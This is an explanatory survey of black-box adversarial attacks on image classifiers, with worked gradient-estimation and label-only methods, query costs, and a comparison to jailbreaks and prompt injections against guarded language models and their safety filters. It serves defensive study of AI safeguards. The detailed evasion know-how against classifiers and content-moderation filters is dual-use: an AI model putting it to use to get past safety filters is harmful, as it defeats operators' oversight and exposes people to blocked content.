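# What a decade of black-box attacks on image classifiers teaches about defending language models

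## Image classifiers, safety filters and what a black-box attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs in which an attacker has changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that a program mistakes a cat for something else. Researchers have also built adversarial examples against spam filters and malware detectors and, in recent years, against large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

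Much of this work concerns the black-box attacker, who has no copy of the model and can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Nearly everyone who uses a commercial AI service is in that position. Companies that sell access to language models now add filters to block dangerous uses. These filters are also classifiers, so their builders may be able to learn from a decade of black-box attacks on image classifiers.

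Two papers from 2013 shaped later research on attacking classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (posted online in 2017), showed how to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" and found that many images made to fool one network also fool others, even networks trained on different data.

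Query attacks appeared in 2016. A query is one input sent to the model and the answer it returns. In February, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) used a remote model's answers to train an imitation of it, then attacked the imitation. In December, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) changed one pixel, or a small set of them, and observed the outputs without training an imitation. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) dates the first zeroth-order attack, ZOO, to November 2017. Around 2023, attention moved to language models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this move left the field with problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

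### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye uses Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs. Its input is 299 pixels wide and 299 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 268,203 numbers between 0 and 1. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using constants called weights that were fixed by training. It produces 1,000 raw outputs, one for each possible label, and a last step, the softmax function, turns them into confidence scores, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. The network's label for the image is the one with the highest score.

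Athalye starts from a photograph of a tabby cat, which the network classifies correctly, and picks "guacamole" as the answer he wants instead. The procedure has two steps, which he repeats 100 times:

1. Compute the gradient of the guacamole score's logarithm, which tells for each of the 268,203 numbers how the score would respond if that number rose a little. Move all the numbers a short way in the direction that raises the score.
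2. Pull back any number that has strayed more than 2/255 from its value in the original photograph.

Athalye prints the loss, the negative logarithm of the guacamole score, during the run. These losses correspond to guacamole probabilities of about 1.5% after ten steps, 56% after twenty and 99% after a hundred. A person still sees the same cat. This is a targeted attack because the attacker chose the wrong label in advance. An untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label, is easier.

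Random noise does not have this effect. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Changes less than a tenth as large, chosen by an optimization procedure, brought accuracy to zero.

The guacamole cat is also fragile, and the attack failed when Athalye rotated the image by 22.5 degrees. *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), from his research group labsix, shows the same weakness, where a slight rotation brings back the label "tabby cat". Athalye fixed this by raising the average guacamole score over many random rotations, with a looser limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel. The resulting image still fooled the classifier when rotated. With a related method, the group printed a plastic turtle that Inception v3 classifies as a rifle from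 every viewpoint.

### How large a change counts as small

With no limit on the changes, an attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of guacamole, and the classifier would correctly label it guacamole. Researchers therefore set a perturbation limit, the largest change an attacker may make, and they usually measure it in one of two ways. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

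Suppose an attacker changes all four pixels of a four-pixel gray image by 4, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The L-infinity distance is 4, and the L2 distance is the square root of 16 + 16 + 16 + 16, which is 8. Another attacker changes only one pixel, by 8, so both distances are 8. An L2 limit of 8 allows both attacks, while an L-infinity limit of 4 allows only the first. Papers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so limits appear as 4/255 or 8/255.

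Neither measure captures what people see, and nobody thinks these limits cover all the attacks that matter. Rando and colleagues call robustness within such a limit necessary but not sufficient, because a model that is robust within it may still fail against other attacks. The limit does provide a fixed task on which to compare attacks and defenses. Outside images, the right measure depends on the material. Biggio and colleagues pointed out that a spammer can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning, and that someone disguising a malicious PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

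### Levels of access

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly, as Athalye did. Attackers without the weights differ in how much they can learn from the model's outputs. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) matched these levels of access to real products of the time. Clarifai's detector for sexual content returned its probability for any image, which gave an attacker all the scores because there were only two classes. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only the top few classes, and Google Photos attached labels without scores.

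Attackers are worst off when they cannot query the target at all. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a malware author who cannot test anything against the victim's detector and has to send a finished file. This attacker builds the adversarial example on their own model and hopes that it transfers to the detector.

Most of the literature uses "black-box" for attackers who can query the model as well as those who can't. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for attackers who can't, and calls the others "gray-box".

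Ilyas and colleagues measured what each loss of information cost their own attacks. They attacked Inception v3 with a limit of 0.05 per pixel value and a randomly chosen target label:

- With all scores, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% succeeded.
- With only the top label and its score, it took 49,624 queries and 93.6% succeeded.
- With only the top label, it took 2.7 million queries and 90% succeeded.

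These figures reflect the algorithms of 2018 as much as the information available to the attacker. When Suya and colleagues later ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries each, a label-only attack mostly beat two attacks that also used the top score. Hiding scores makes the attacker's problem harder in principle, but how much harder depends on how good label-only attacks have become.

### Why the black-box case matters for deployed services

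White-box results don't show whether an outsider could attack a classifier run as an online service, because the company keeps the weights private. Papernot and colleagues supplied much of the missing evidence. They had three companies' services train models, used only the labels those models returned to build imitations, and crafted adversarial examples on the imitations. The model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. Ilyas and colleagues later carried out a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, which had several thousand labels and returned scores whose meaning was unclear.

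Outsiders do pay for their queries. At Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand, a million queries came to $2,400. On a service that looks for forbidden content, money may be the smaller part of the bill. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, separate flagged queries, which the classifier labels as bad, from all others, and write the attacker's cost as

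cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

where a flag can mean throttling or the loss of the account. In their tests of existing label-only attacks, half or more of the queries would have raised a flag. The most economical attack needed a median of 328 queries per image, 244 of them flagged. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) gives an example in which an account is suspended after about five to ten flagged uploads. At ten per account, 244 flags would use up some 25 accounts for a single picture.

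### A language model and its guards

Companies usually sell a language model as part of a larger system. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such system, built around a model the company released in June 2026. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each exchange and block it when the request or the answer looks harmful. The company also analyzes past traffic for patterns of misuse. A follow-up post adds access controls to the list. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report describes one form of access control, which lets some manually vetted users work with models whose output these classifiers do not restrict. OpenAI lists comparable layers for GPT-6 Astra, including monitoring that can stop activity.

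A safety filter is a classifier that screens prompts, answers or both. Like the malware detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked, it typically computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Biggio and colleagues noted that an attack that barely crosses the threshold is easy to stop, because the operator can move the threshold slightly. For Fable 5, Anthropic similarly set the classifiers to block even requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look clearly safe, accepting that many legitimate users would have requests blocked.

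The two filters can be combined. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an earlier design judged prompts and answers separately, and that attackers exploited this because an answer can look harmless without its prompt. The newer design reads both together. To save computation, a probe of the model's internal activations screens all traffic first and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

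An outsider sees only an answer, a refusal, or a notice that the system has blocked the request. Fable 5 does show users such a notice, and an older model handles the request instead. The notice in effect reveals the filter's label but not its score, so anyone probing the filter is close to the label-only position. The model itself returns whole paragraphs, which can reveal far more than a label. Unlike in the guacamole example, the attacker can shape the answer filter's input only indirectly, because the attacker writes the prompt but the model writes the text that the filter inspects.

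### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is user input that gets a language model to give help it was built to refuse. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behavior, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviors and worry the company most. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of someone else, who hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model follows when it reads that content for the user.

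A jailbreaker reads every reply and can adjust the next attempt. Someone who plants instructions in a web page is in a position similar to the malware author's, and may never learn what the model did with them unless they first test them on their own account. The two attackers' requests also differ. An injected instruction can be as ordinary as forwarding a message and do harm only because the user never wanted it. A filter that looks for dangerous subject matter therefore has little to detect.

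### The two settings side by side

Rando and colleagues trace several of the differences between images and text to the fact that the right label for an image depends on the image, while a language model should not produce dangerous instructions whatever the prompt. Limiting how much an attacker can change an image makes sense because turning a picture of a cat into a real picture of a dog changes the right answer, so it isn't an attack. An attack on a language model has no particular starting text to stay close to. Words are also discrete, so an attacker can't shift one by 2/255 as they can a pixel. Rando and colleagues argue that this weakens automated search so much that people still find the strongest attacks by hand. It is also hard to determine whether an attack has succeeded, because "harmful" has no formal definition and a human or machine has to judge.

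| | Image classifier | Guarded language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Pixel values of a given image, within a perturbation limit such as 8/255 | Any text, over one or many turns, with no agreed limit; in a prompt injection, only the outside content |
| What feedback returns | All scores, the top scores, the label alone, or nothing | An answer, a refusal or a block notice; filter scores stay hidden |
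| How the search proceeds | Automatically, along gradients or estimates of them, or by random trial | By hand, by automated search over words, or by a mix of the two |
| What counts as success | A wrong label, or the particular wrong label the attacker chose | For a jailbreak, an answer that a judge considers harmful; for a prompt injection, an action against the user's intent |
| What each query costs | A small fee; on content-moderation services, also the risk of a flag against the account | A fee that grows with the length of the text; blocked requests can also leave a trail for later misuse analysis |

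## Estimating gradients from a classifier's scores

Athalye needed the network's weights to compute how the guacamole score would respond to a small change in each of the photograph's 268,203 numbers. An attacker who sees only confidence scores can instead measure those responses by raising one number slightly, sending in the image and checking whether the score went up. Improving an input using only function values is called zeroth-order optimization. Its weakness is that it takes many queries, but researchers soon found ways to reduce the number.

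### Measuring one pixel at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, started from a strong white-box attack by the security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Both attacks look for the image that makes this total as small as possible:

total = (L2 distance from the original image)² + c × loss

The constant c sets how much a wrong label counts against a visible change. For a targeted attack, the loss is

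loss = max(highest log score among the other labels − log score of the target label, 0)

The loss is positive while any other label scores higher than the target and reaches zero once the target catches up. After that, the attack only has to reduce the distance. Carlini and Wagner computed their loss from the network's raw outputs, which an outsider cannot see, so Chen and colleagues used logarithms of the confidence scores. Logarithms help because a trained network often puts nearly all its confidence in one label. If the target's score rises from 0.0006% to 0.006%, the score itself barely changes, but the tenfold gain is clear in its logarithm.

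To learn how the total f responds to one number in the image, the attacker queries the model twice, once with that number raised by a small step h and once with it lowered:

slope ≈ [f(number raised by h) − f(number lowered by h)] / 2h

The symmetric difference quotient estimates the slope of f by raising and lowering one input number by h, then dividing the difference in f by 2h. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001. If f is 5.0003 with the number raised and 5.0001 with it lowered, the slope is 0.0002 / 0.0002 = 1, so an attacker trying to reduce f should lower the number. Such a small step suits a laboratory test better than a real service, because ordinary image files store each color in 256 levels about 0.004 apart and cannot represent changes this small.

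Estimating one gradient with two queries for each of the image's 268,203 numbers takes 536,406 queries. An attacker who changes each number in only one direction, and compares each resulting score with that of the unchanged image, still needs 268,204. Athalye's attack took 100 steps. At two queries per number, mislabeling one image of a cat in that many steps would take 53.6 million queries and cost almost $129,000 at Clarifai's 2018 price.

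Chen and colleagues' attack therefore changes the image without first estimating the full gradient. It picks 128 numbers at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, adjusts them and repeats. Optimization researchers call this coordinate descent.

Three techniques made the attack practical on large images. The most important was to search a smaller space, by designing a noise pattern of only 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) and enlarging it to full size before adding it to the photograph. A pattern that coarse may not fool the network, so the second technique, a hierarchical version of the attack, moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 pixels as it goes on. The third is importance sampling, which is used to choose which numbers to measure. The attack divides the image into 8 by 8 regions and samples more often from those where the noise has already changed most, which tend to lie near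 the main object.

To test all three techniques together, the researchers chose a photograph of a bagel that had resisted even an untargeted attack with the smallest pattern. Inception v3 was 97% confident in "bagel" and gave the target, "grand piano", 0.0006%. The attack succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. Without importance sampling it took 17,403 rounds, and without the hierarchical scheme it failed. Because the test used only one image, it shows that the techniques can matter but provides little evidence of how much they usually reduce the number of queries.

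On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, ZOO fooled the network in every untargeted attempt and 96.8% of targeted ones, with changes almost as small as those of the white-box attack. Targeted attacks built on an imitation of the same network, following Papernot and colleagues, succeeded at most 11.5% of the time. On ImageNet, ZOO's untargeted attacks succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, using up to 384,000 queries for each. The white-box attack succeeded on all 150 with changes about a third as large.

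### Probing all pixels at once

A month after ZOO, a cheaper estimator appeared in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), an early version of the 2018 paper by Ilyas and colleagues. They adapted natural evolution strategies (NES), an existing method for optimizing without derivatives. Each probe changes every pixel at the same time:

1. Draw a random pattern u, with one number from a bell curve for every number in the image.
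2. Query the image with a faint copy of the pattern added, then with the same copy subtracted.
3. Multiply the pattern by the difference between the two scores for the target label.
4. Repeat with n patterns and average the results.

As a formula, with P for the target's score and σ for the strength of the pattern,

gradient ≈ (1 / 2σn) × sum of [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] × u over the n patterns

The attack reverses the sign of each pattern that lowers the score before averaging all the patterns, so the average tends to point toward higher scores.

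Take an image with only two pixels. Suppose the target's score rises by 3 for each unit of brightness added to the left pixel and by 1 for each unit added to the right one. The true gradient is (3, 1), but the attacker does not know this and tries three random patterns:

| Pattern | Measured slope along it | Pattern × slope |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | (2, −2) |
| (−0.5, 2) | 0.5 | (−0.25, 1) |
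| (1, 1) | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Average | | (1.9, 1) |

An attacker who used only the top row would wrongly darken the right pixel, and one who used only the row below it would wrongly darken the left. The average brightens both pixels and points within about 9 degrees of the true gradient. Its length is wrong, but that doesn't affect the attack, because Ilyas and colleagues use only the sign of each entry and move every pixel by the same small amount.

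With two pixels, the method took six queries, while measuring both slopes directly would have taken four. On large images it needs fewer than direct measurement, because the attacker can choose the number of queries per step regardless of image size. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 per step, whereas measuring the full gradient pixel by pixel takes 536,406.

An estimate from 50 queries is very poor. With 25 random patterns and 268,203 unknowns, its cosine similarity to the true gradient is typically about √(25 / 268,203), or 0.01, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The attack still succeeds because it takes many steps. Its median of 11,550 queries corresponds to 231 steps, over which the small correct part of each estimate adds up while the errors point in a different direction each time.

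Another experiment shows that an attack can succeed with a very rough gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, gave an attacker the correct sign of the gradient for a random 20% of the numbers in an image and chose the remaining signs at random. Changing each number by 0.05 in the direction of its sign, in a single step, made the network misclassify more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

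Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on 1,000 images, capping each attack at a million queries. When the service returns only the top label and its score, their attack starts from a photograph of the target class, because the service wouldn't report the target's score for the original photograph. The attack then gradually blends in the original, using NES after each blend to raise the target's score again. When the service returned only labels, they first had to estimate a score for each probe from how the target label ranked across 50 noisy copies, which largely explains why that attack took millions of queries.

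They used the blending method against Google Cloud Vision. For a photograph of skiers, the service returned labels such as "skiing" but not "dog". Starting from a photograph of a dog, the attack produced an image that looked like the skiers but had "dog" as its top label, with a score of 91%. Each pixel value could differ from the skiing photograph by up to 0.1, twice the limit in the laboratory tests. This example shows that the method can work on a commercial product, but one photograph is not enough to estimate a success rate.

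### Using what the attacker already knows

*Prior Convictions* also shows that least squares, a standard way to recover unknown numbers from too few measurements, is optimal in a statistical sense when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. NES gives almost the same answer because random patterns in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so such an attacker has little room to improve on it. The proof's explicit bound on the gap between the two methods is loose. For 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized image, it allows a gap larger than any that could occur.

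Attackers know something about the gradient before they estimate it. Gradients at successive steps of an attack have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Neighboring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, just as they tend to have similar colors. An attacker can therefore estimate a single value for each 6-by-6 tile of pixels, which reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of 36 and still gives a direction close to that of the true gradient.

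The paper builds both facts into a bandit algorithm, named after gambling problems in which a player learns only the payout of the slot machine they chose. The attacker keeps a running guess at the gradient, with one value per tile and color. In each round, they make two variants of the guess by adding and subtracting a random pattern, then use two queries to test the image shifted slightly along each variant. They adjust the guess toward the variant that increased the classifier's error more, move the image along the updated guess, and carry that guess into the next round.

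In untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with at most 10,000 queries per image, NES failed on 22.2% of images and the bandit attack on 4.6%. Successful attacks took an average of 1,735 queries with NES and 1,117 with the bandit attack. But on VGG16, an older network, the bandit attack failed more often than NES (17.2% against 11.6%) when changes to the image were limited by L2 distance, although the researchers had not retuned either method for that network.

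Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, combined random directions with ZOO's small search space. Until the attack first succeeds, they draw a single random direction u per step and compare the image with a slightly shifted copy:

gradient ≈ b × [f(x + βu) − f(x)] / β × u

Here β is the size of the shift and b is a scaling constant. Each step takes two queries. After the first success, the attack can average over more directions to make the change less visible, but using more than four directions helps little.

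Tu and colleagues cite results in which the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to √(d/T), where d is the number of unknowns, so doubling d doubles the number of steps needed for the same accuracy. Random directions keep the number of queries per step low, but a large image still takes more steps. AutoZOOM therefore searches over only 3,072 numbers and expands them to a full-size pattern, either by plain resizing or with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and restore them.

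In targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images, ZOO succeeded 76% of the time and needed an average of 2,226,405 queries. AutoZOOM with the autoencoder succeeded every time and needed an average of 13,525. With plain resizing it needed 14,229, so the autoencoder added little. The version of ZOO in this comparison already searched the small space, so most of the reduction in queries came from using random directions. AutoZOOM still needed the small space, because it could not succeed within 200,000 queries when it searched the full image. NES had succeeded without a small space, perhaps because it averaged many probes per step and worked under a different kind of limit.

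AutoZOOM's first successes changed the image about three times as much as ZOO's, but that explains little of the reduction in queries. Tu and colleagues found that AutoZOOM needed an average of 14,915 queries to get below the same distortion threshold that ZOO needed about 2.3 million to get below.

### How far the price fell

The table gives published results for these attacks and for a method from *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020). That method reuses the same queries to estimate how sensitive the model's scores are to changes in each direction, and rescales its steps accordingly. All rows are for Inception v3 on ImageNet except the last, which comes from *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019).

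| Attack and year | Results from | Goal | Limit on the change | Success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, 2017 | Tu and colleagues | Targeted | None fixed; L2 distance kept small | 76% | 2,226,405 (mean) |
| ZOO, 2017 | Tu and colleagues | Untargeted | None fixed; L2 distance kept small | 94% | 271,628 (mean) |
| NES, 2018 | Ilyas and colleagues | Targeted | L-infinity, 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
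| NES, 2018 | *Prior Convictions* | Untargeted | L-infinity | 77.8% | 1,735 (mean) |
| Bandits, 2018 | *Prior Convictions* | Untargeted | L-infinity | 95.4% | 1,117 (mean) |
| AutoZOOM, 2018 | Tu and colleagues | Targeted | None fixed; L2 distance kept small | 100% | 13,525 (mean) |
| AutoZOOM, 2018 | Tu and colleagues | Untargeted | None fixed; L2 distance kept small | 100% | 1,695 (mean) |
| Natural gradient, 2020 | Zhao and colleagues | Untargeted | L-infinity, 0.2 | 97% | 582 (mean) |
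| Bandits on CIFAR-10, 2018 | *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* | Untargeted | L-infinity, 8/255 | 38.6% | 1,877 (mean), 459 (median) |

Only results from the same paper and for the same goal are safe to compare. Ilyas and colleagues declined to compare NES directly with ZOO, partly because NES works within an L-infinity limit while ZOO minimizes L2 distance. Reported figures can differ widely even for the same attack on the same network. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 16,800 queries for untargeted ZOO attacks on Inception v3, a sixteenth of the figure from Tu and colleagues.

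Averages can also mislead because they usually leave out failed attacks, so an attack that also succeeds on difficult images appears to need more queries. In *Prior Convictions*, a bandit attack that used only the similarity between successive steps averaged 1,781 queries, slightly more than NES, but failed half as often. On the images where NES also succeeded, the bandit attack averaged 1,214 queries and NES averaged 1,735. The CIFAR-10 row shows how a few difficult images can pull the mean to four times the median. The success rate in that row is low because the network is difficult to attack, and even a white-box attack succeeded only 47.2% of the time.

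Tests under uniform conditions confirm the general trend. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) tested four attacks with the same perturbation limit of 0.05 and the same limit of 10,000 queries. NES failed most often and used the most queries, and the bandit attack did better. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), a random-search method that does not estimate gradients, used the fewest queries. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 29 query attacks in a common framework and found marked progress since 2018. Until 2022, however, most new score-based attacks improved either the success rate or the query count, but seldom both. The best results now come from attacks that combine queries with gradients from the attacker's own models.

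Keeping the weights secret makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. In a white-box test on ImageNet by Zhao and colleagues, ordinary gradient descent needed an average of 5.6 gradient computations per image at a limit of 0.05. Their best black-box attack needed 582 queries at a looser limit. Secrecy thus increased the attacker's work perhaps a hundredfold, but later attacks needed fewer queries. At Clarifai's rate, the targeted attacks that Tu and colleagues ran would have cost about $5,300 per image with ZOO and $32 with AutoZOOM, which appeared the following year. *Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026) describes score-based attacks that need only dozens of queries. The early estimators also remain in use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (November 2026) builds NES and the bandit method into an attack that uses an image generator.

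Tu and colleagues warned that inefficient attacks can give a false sense of a model's robustness, which applies equally to a safety filter whose weights are secret. If the best known attack on the filter takes two million queries, that number may reflect the attack's inefficiency more than the filter's robustness. The query reductions in this section may not carry over to such filters, because they depend on visible scores and on inputs that an attacker can change by tiny amounts. A defender who relies on hidden scores and the discreteness of text still has to determine how much harder each one makes an attack, and for how long.

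## Random search, label-only attacks and transferred examples

An attacker can use a classifier's answers without estimating a gradient from them. Square Attack, which used the fewest queries in the 2022 comparison, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified. Other attacks use only the classifier's labels. Others build the adversarial example on a different model, sometimes without querying the target before sending it.

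### Random squares

Andriushchenko and colleagues built Square Attack on random search, a method from the 1960s that proposes a random change, keeps it if the result improves and otherwise discards it. The attack needs the classifier's scores only to compute

loss = score of the correct label − highest score among the other labels

Once the loss falls below zero, the classifier's label is wrong and the attack stops. With a limit of ε on the change to each number in the image, an untargeted attack runs as follows:

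1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colors by ε, at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each color, set the change inside the whole square to either +ε or −ε, again at random.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the new square if the loss fell, and undo it if not.
4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the attack goes on.

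Every number in the image therefore differs from the original by the full ε, except where that would take it outside the range from 0 to 1. Successful L-infinity attacks usually make changes of this size anyway, so the search loses little by ignoring smaller ones.

The size of the squares follows from the share p of the image that one step may change. For an image w pixels wide and high,

side = √(p × w²)

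With p at 5% and an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the square's side is √(0.05 × 50,176), or about 50 pixels. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p eight times, first after 10 queries and last after 8,000. The side shrinks to about 35 pixels after the first halving and about 3 after the last.

Squares suit the way these networks process images. Their early layers slide small square grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. A change can affect a filter's output most when it covers the whole grid, and the grid fits inside a square in more positions than inside any other shape of the same area. To check this reasoning, the researchers replaced one part of the attack at a time on a network called ResNet-50. Changing the same number of pixels scattered at random, each with its own random sign, took an average of 401 queries. Grouping the pixels into squares cut this to 153, and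 using one sign per color throughout each square cut it to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the median from 11 queries to 26.

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, with perturbations limited to 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Network | Square Attack: failures | Queries (mean / median) | Bandit attack: failures | Queries (mean / median) |
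|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 / 24 | 3.4% | 957 / 218 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 / 11 | 1.4% | 727 / 136 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 / 1 | 2.0% | 394 / 36 |

The median attack on VGG-16 took a single query, so the stripes alone succeeded on at least half of the images. At Clarifai's 2018 price, the average attack on ResNet-50 would have cost 18 cents.

Random search sometimes beats attacks that use the network's weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested their random search method, Square Attack, on two defended networks for handwritten digits that many researchers had already attacked with full access. On one, trained with a defense called TRADES, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy (the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack) to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best earlier attack. On the other, from a group led by Aleksander Mądry,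 it lowered robust accuracy to 88.25%, and the best white-box attack did slightly better, at 88.13%. These runs restarted the attack 50 times with up to 20,000 queries each, which is practical for testing a defense but not for attacking a paid service.

The gap was much wider where a defense had gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker while adversarial examples still exist. Mądry's group had trained its network against L-infinity changes. When the attacker could instead make changes of up to 2.5 in L2 distance, a standard white-box attack with 100 restarts left 36.0% robust accuracy, while one run of Square Attack left 2.4%. SignHunter, another score-based attack, left 94.9%, so black-box access alone doesn't explain Square Attack's result. SignHunter tried only a narrow set of changes, and few of those worked under an L2 limit.

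### Following the boundary with yes-or-no answers

Square Attack uses the classifier's scores, which show whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. An attacker who sees only labels gets the same label back after almost any small change to a correctly classified photograph, and so can't tell which change to try next.

The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), solves this problem by starting with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moving it toward the original photograph while keeping the label wrong. For a targeted attack, it starts with a photograph of the target class. The image then moves along the decision boundary, which separates images that get the correct label from those that don't.

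Each step starts with a small random sideways move that keeps the image at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, the attack moves the image slightly closer to the original and keeps the new image only if the label remains wrong. The attack also uses the sideways moves to adjust its step length. Where the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of a step, about half of these moves should stay on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps.

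On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, typically less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. It needed 1.2 million queries per image, which would cost $2,880 at Clarifai's price. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. But no attacker needs changes smaller than an image file can store, and one who only wants to avoid notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the image clearly looked like a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still labeled it a Dalmatian.

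Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, one for brand names and one for celebrities, using only the top name each returned. These models were harder to fool than ImageNet networks. In most of the successful images, pixels typically changed by roughly 8 to 25 brightness levels, and in some the noise was slightly visible. The paper shows ten examples and gives no success rate.

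The Boundary Attack discards every step that fails. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses the failures, because a query that returns the correct label still gives information about where the boundary lies. The attack repeats three operations.

The attack first finds the boundary by binary search. Suppose the attacker mixes the original photograph with a misclassified image, and the label flips when the mix contains 30% of the misclassified one. A query at 50% returns a wrong label, so the boundary lies below 50%. A query at 25% returns the correct label, and queries at 37.5% and 31.25% return wrong ones. These four queries place the boundary between 25% and 31.25%, and each further query halves that interval. For a color image 224 pixels wide, the precision the paper recommends for L2 attacks takes 26 queries.

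From a point x on the boundary, the attack then estimates which direction leads most directly into the wrong-label region. It draws B random directions u of equal length, shifts the image a small distance δ along each, and computes

direction ≈ (1 / B) × sum of φ × u over the B directions

where φ is +1 if the shifted image gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the correct one. The formula resembles the NES estimate, with a yes or no in place of the difference between two scores. It works only near the boundary, since elsewhere all the answers come back the same.

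Take again an image of two pixels with a true gradient of (3, 1), which here points into the wrong-label region. Four probes might give these results:

| Probe u | Label | φ × u |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, 0.6) | Correct | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (0, 1) | Wrong | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Wrong | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | Wrong | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Average | | (0.5, 0.1) |

The average points within about 7 degrees of the true gradient, although each probe returned at most one bit. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that, for a point exactly on the boundary, the estimate's expected direction approaches that of the true gradient as δ shrinks. A real image has far more unknowns, so the attack uses 100 probes in its first round and more in later rounds.

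Finally, the attack takes a step in the estimated direction, halving the step size until the classifier mislabels the resulting image, and starts the next binary search from that image. The search usually finds a boundary point closer to the original photograph than the previous one.

The table gives the median L-infinity change that each of three label-only attacks reached on ResNet-50 after a given number of queries, across 100 ImageNet images. Bhambri and colleagues describe Opt-Attack as using binary search to measure the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction. Because this distance is a real number, the attacker can then reduce it by zeroth-order optimization.

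| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| Opt-Attack | Untargeted | 0.287 | 0.271 | 0.248 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Untargeted | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
| Opt-Attack | Targeted | 0.872 | 0.615 | 0.486 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Targeted | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

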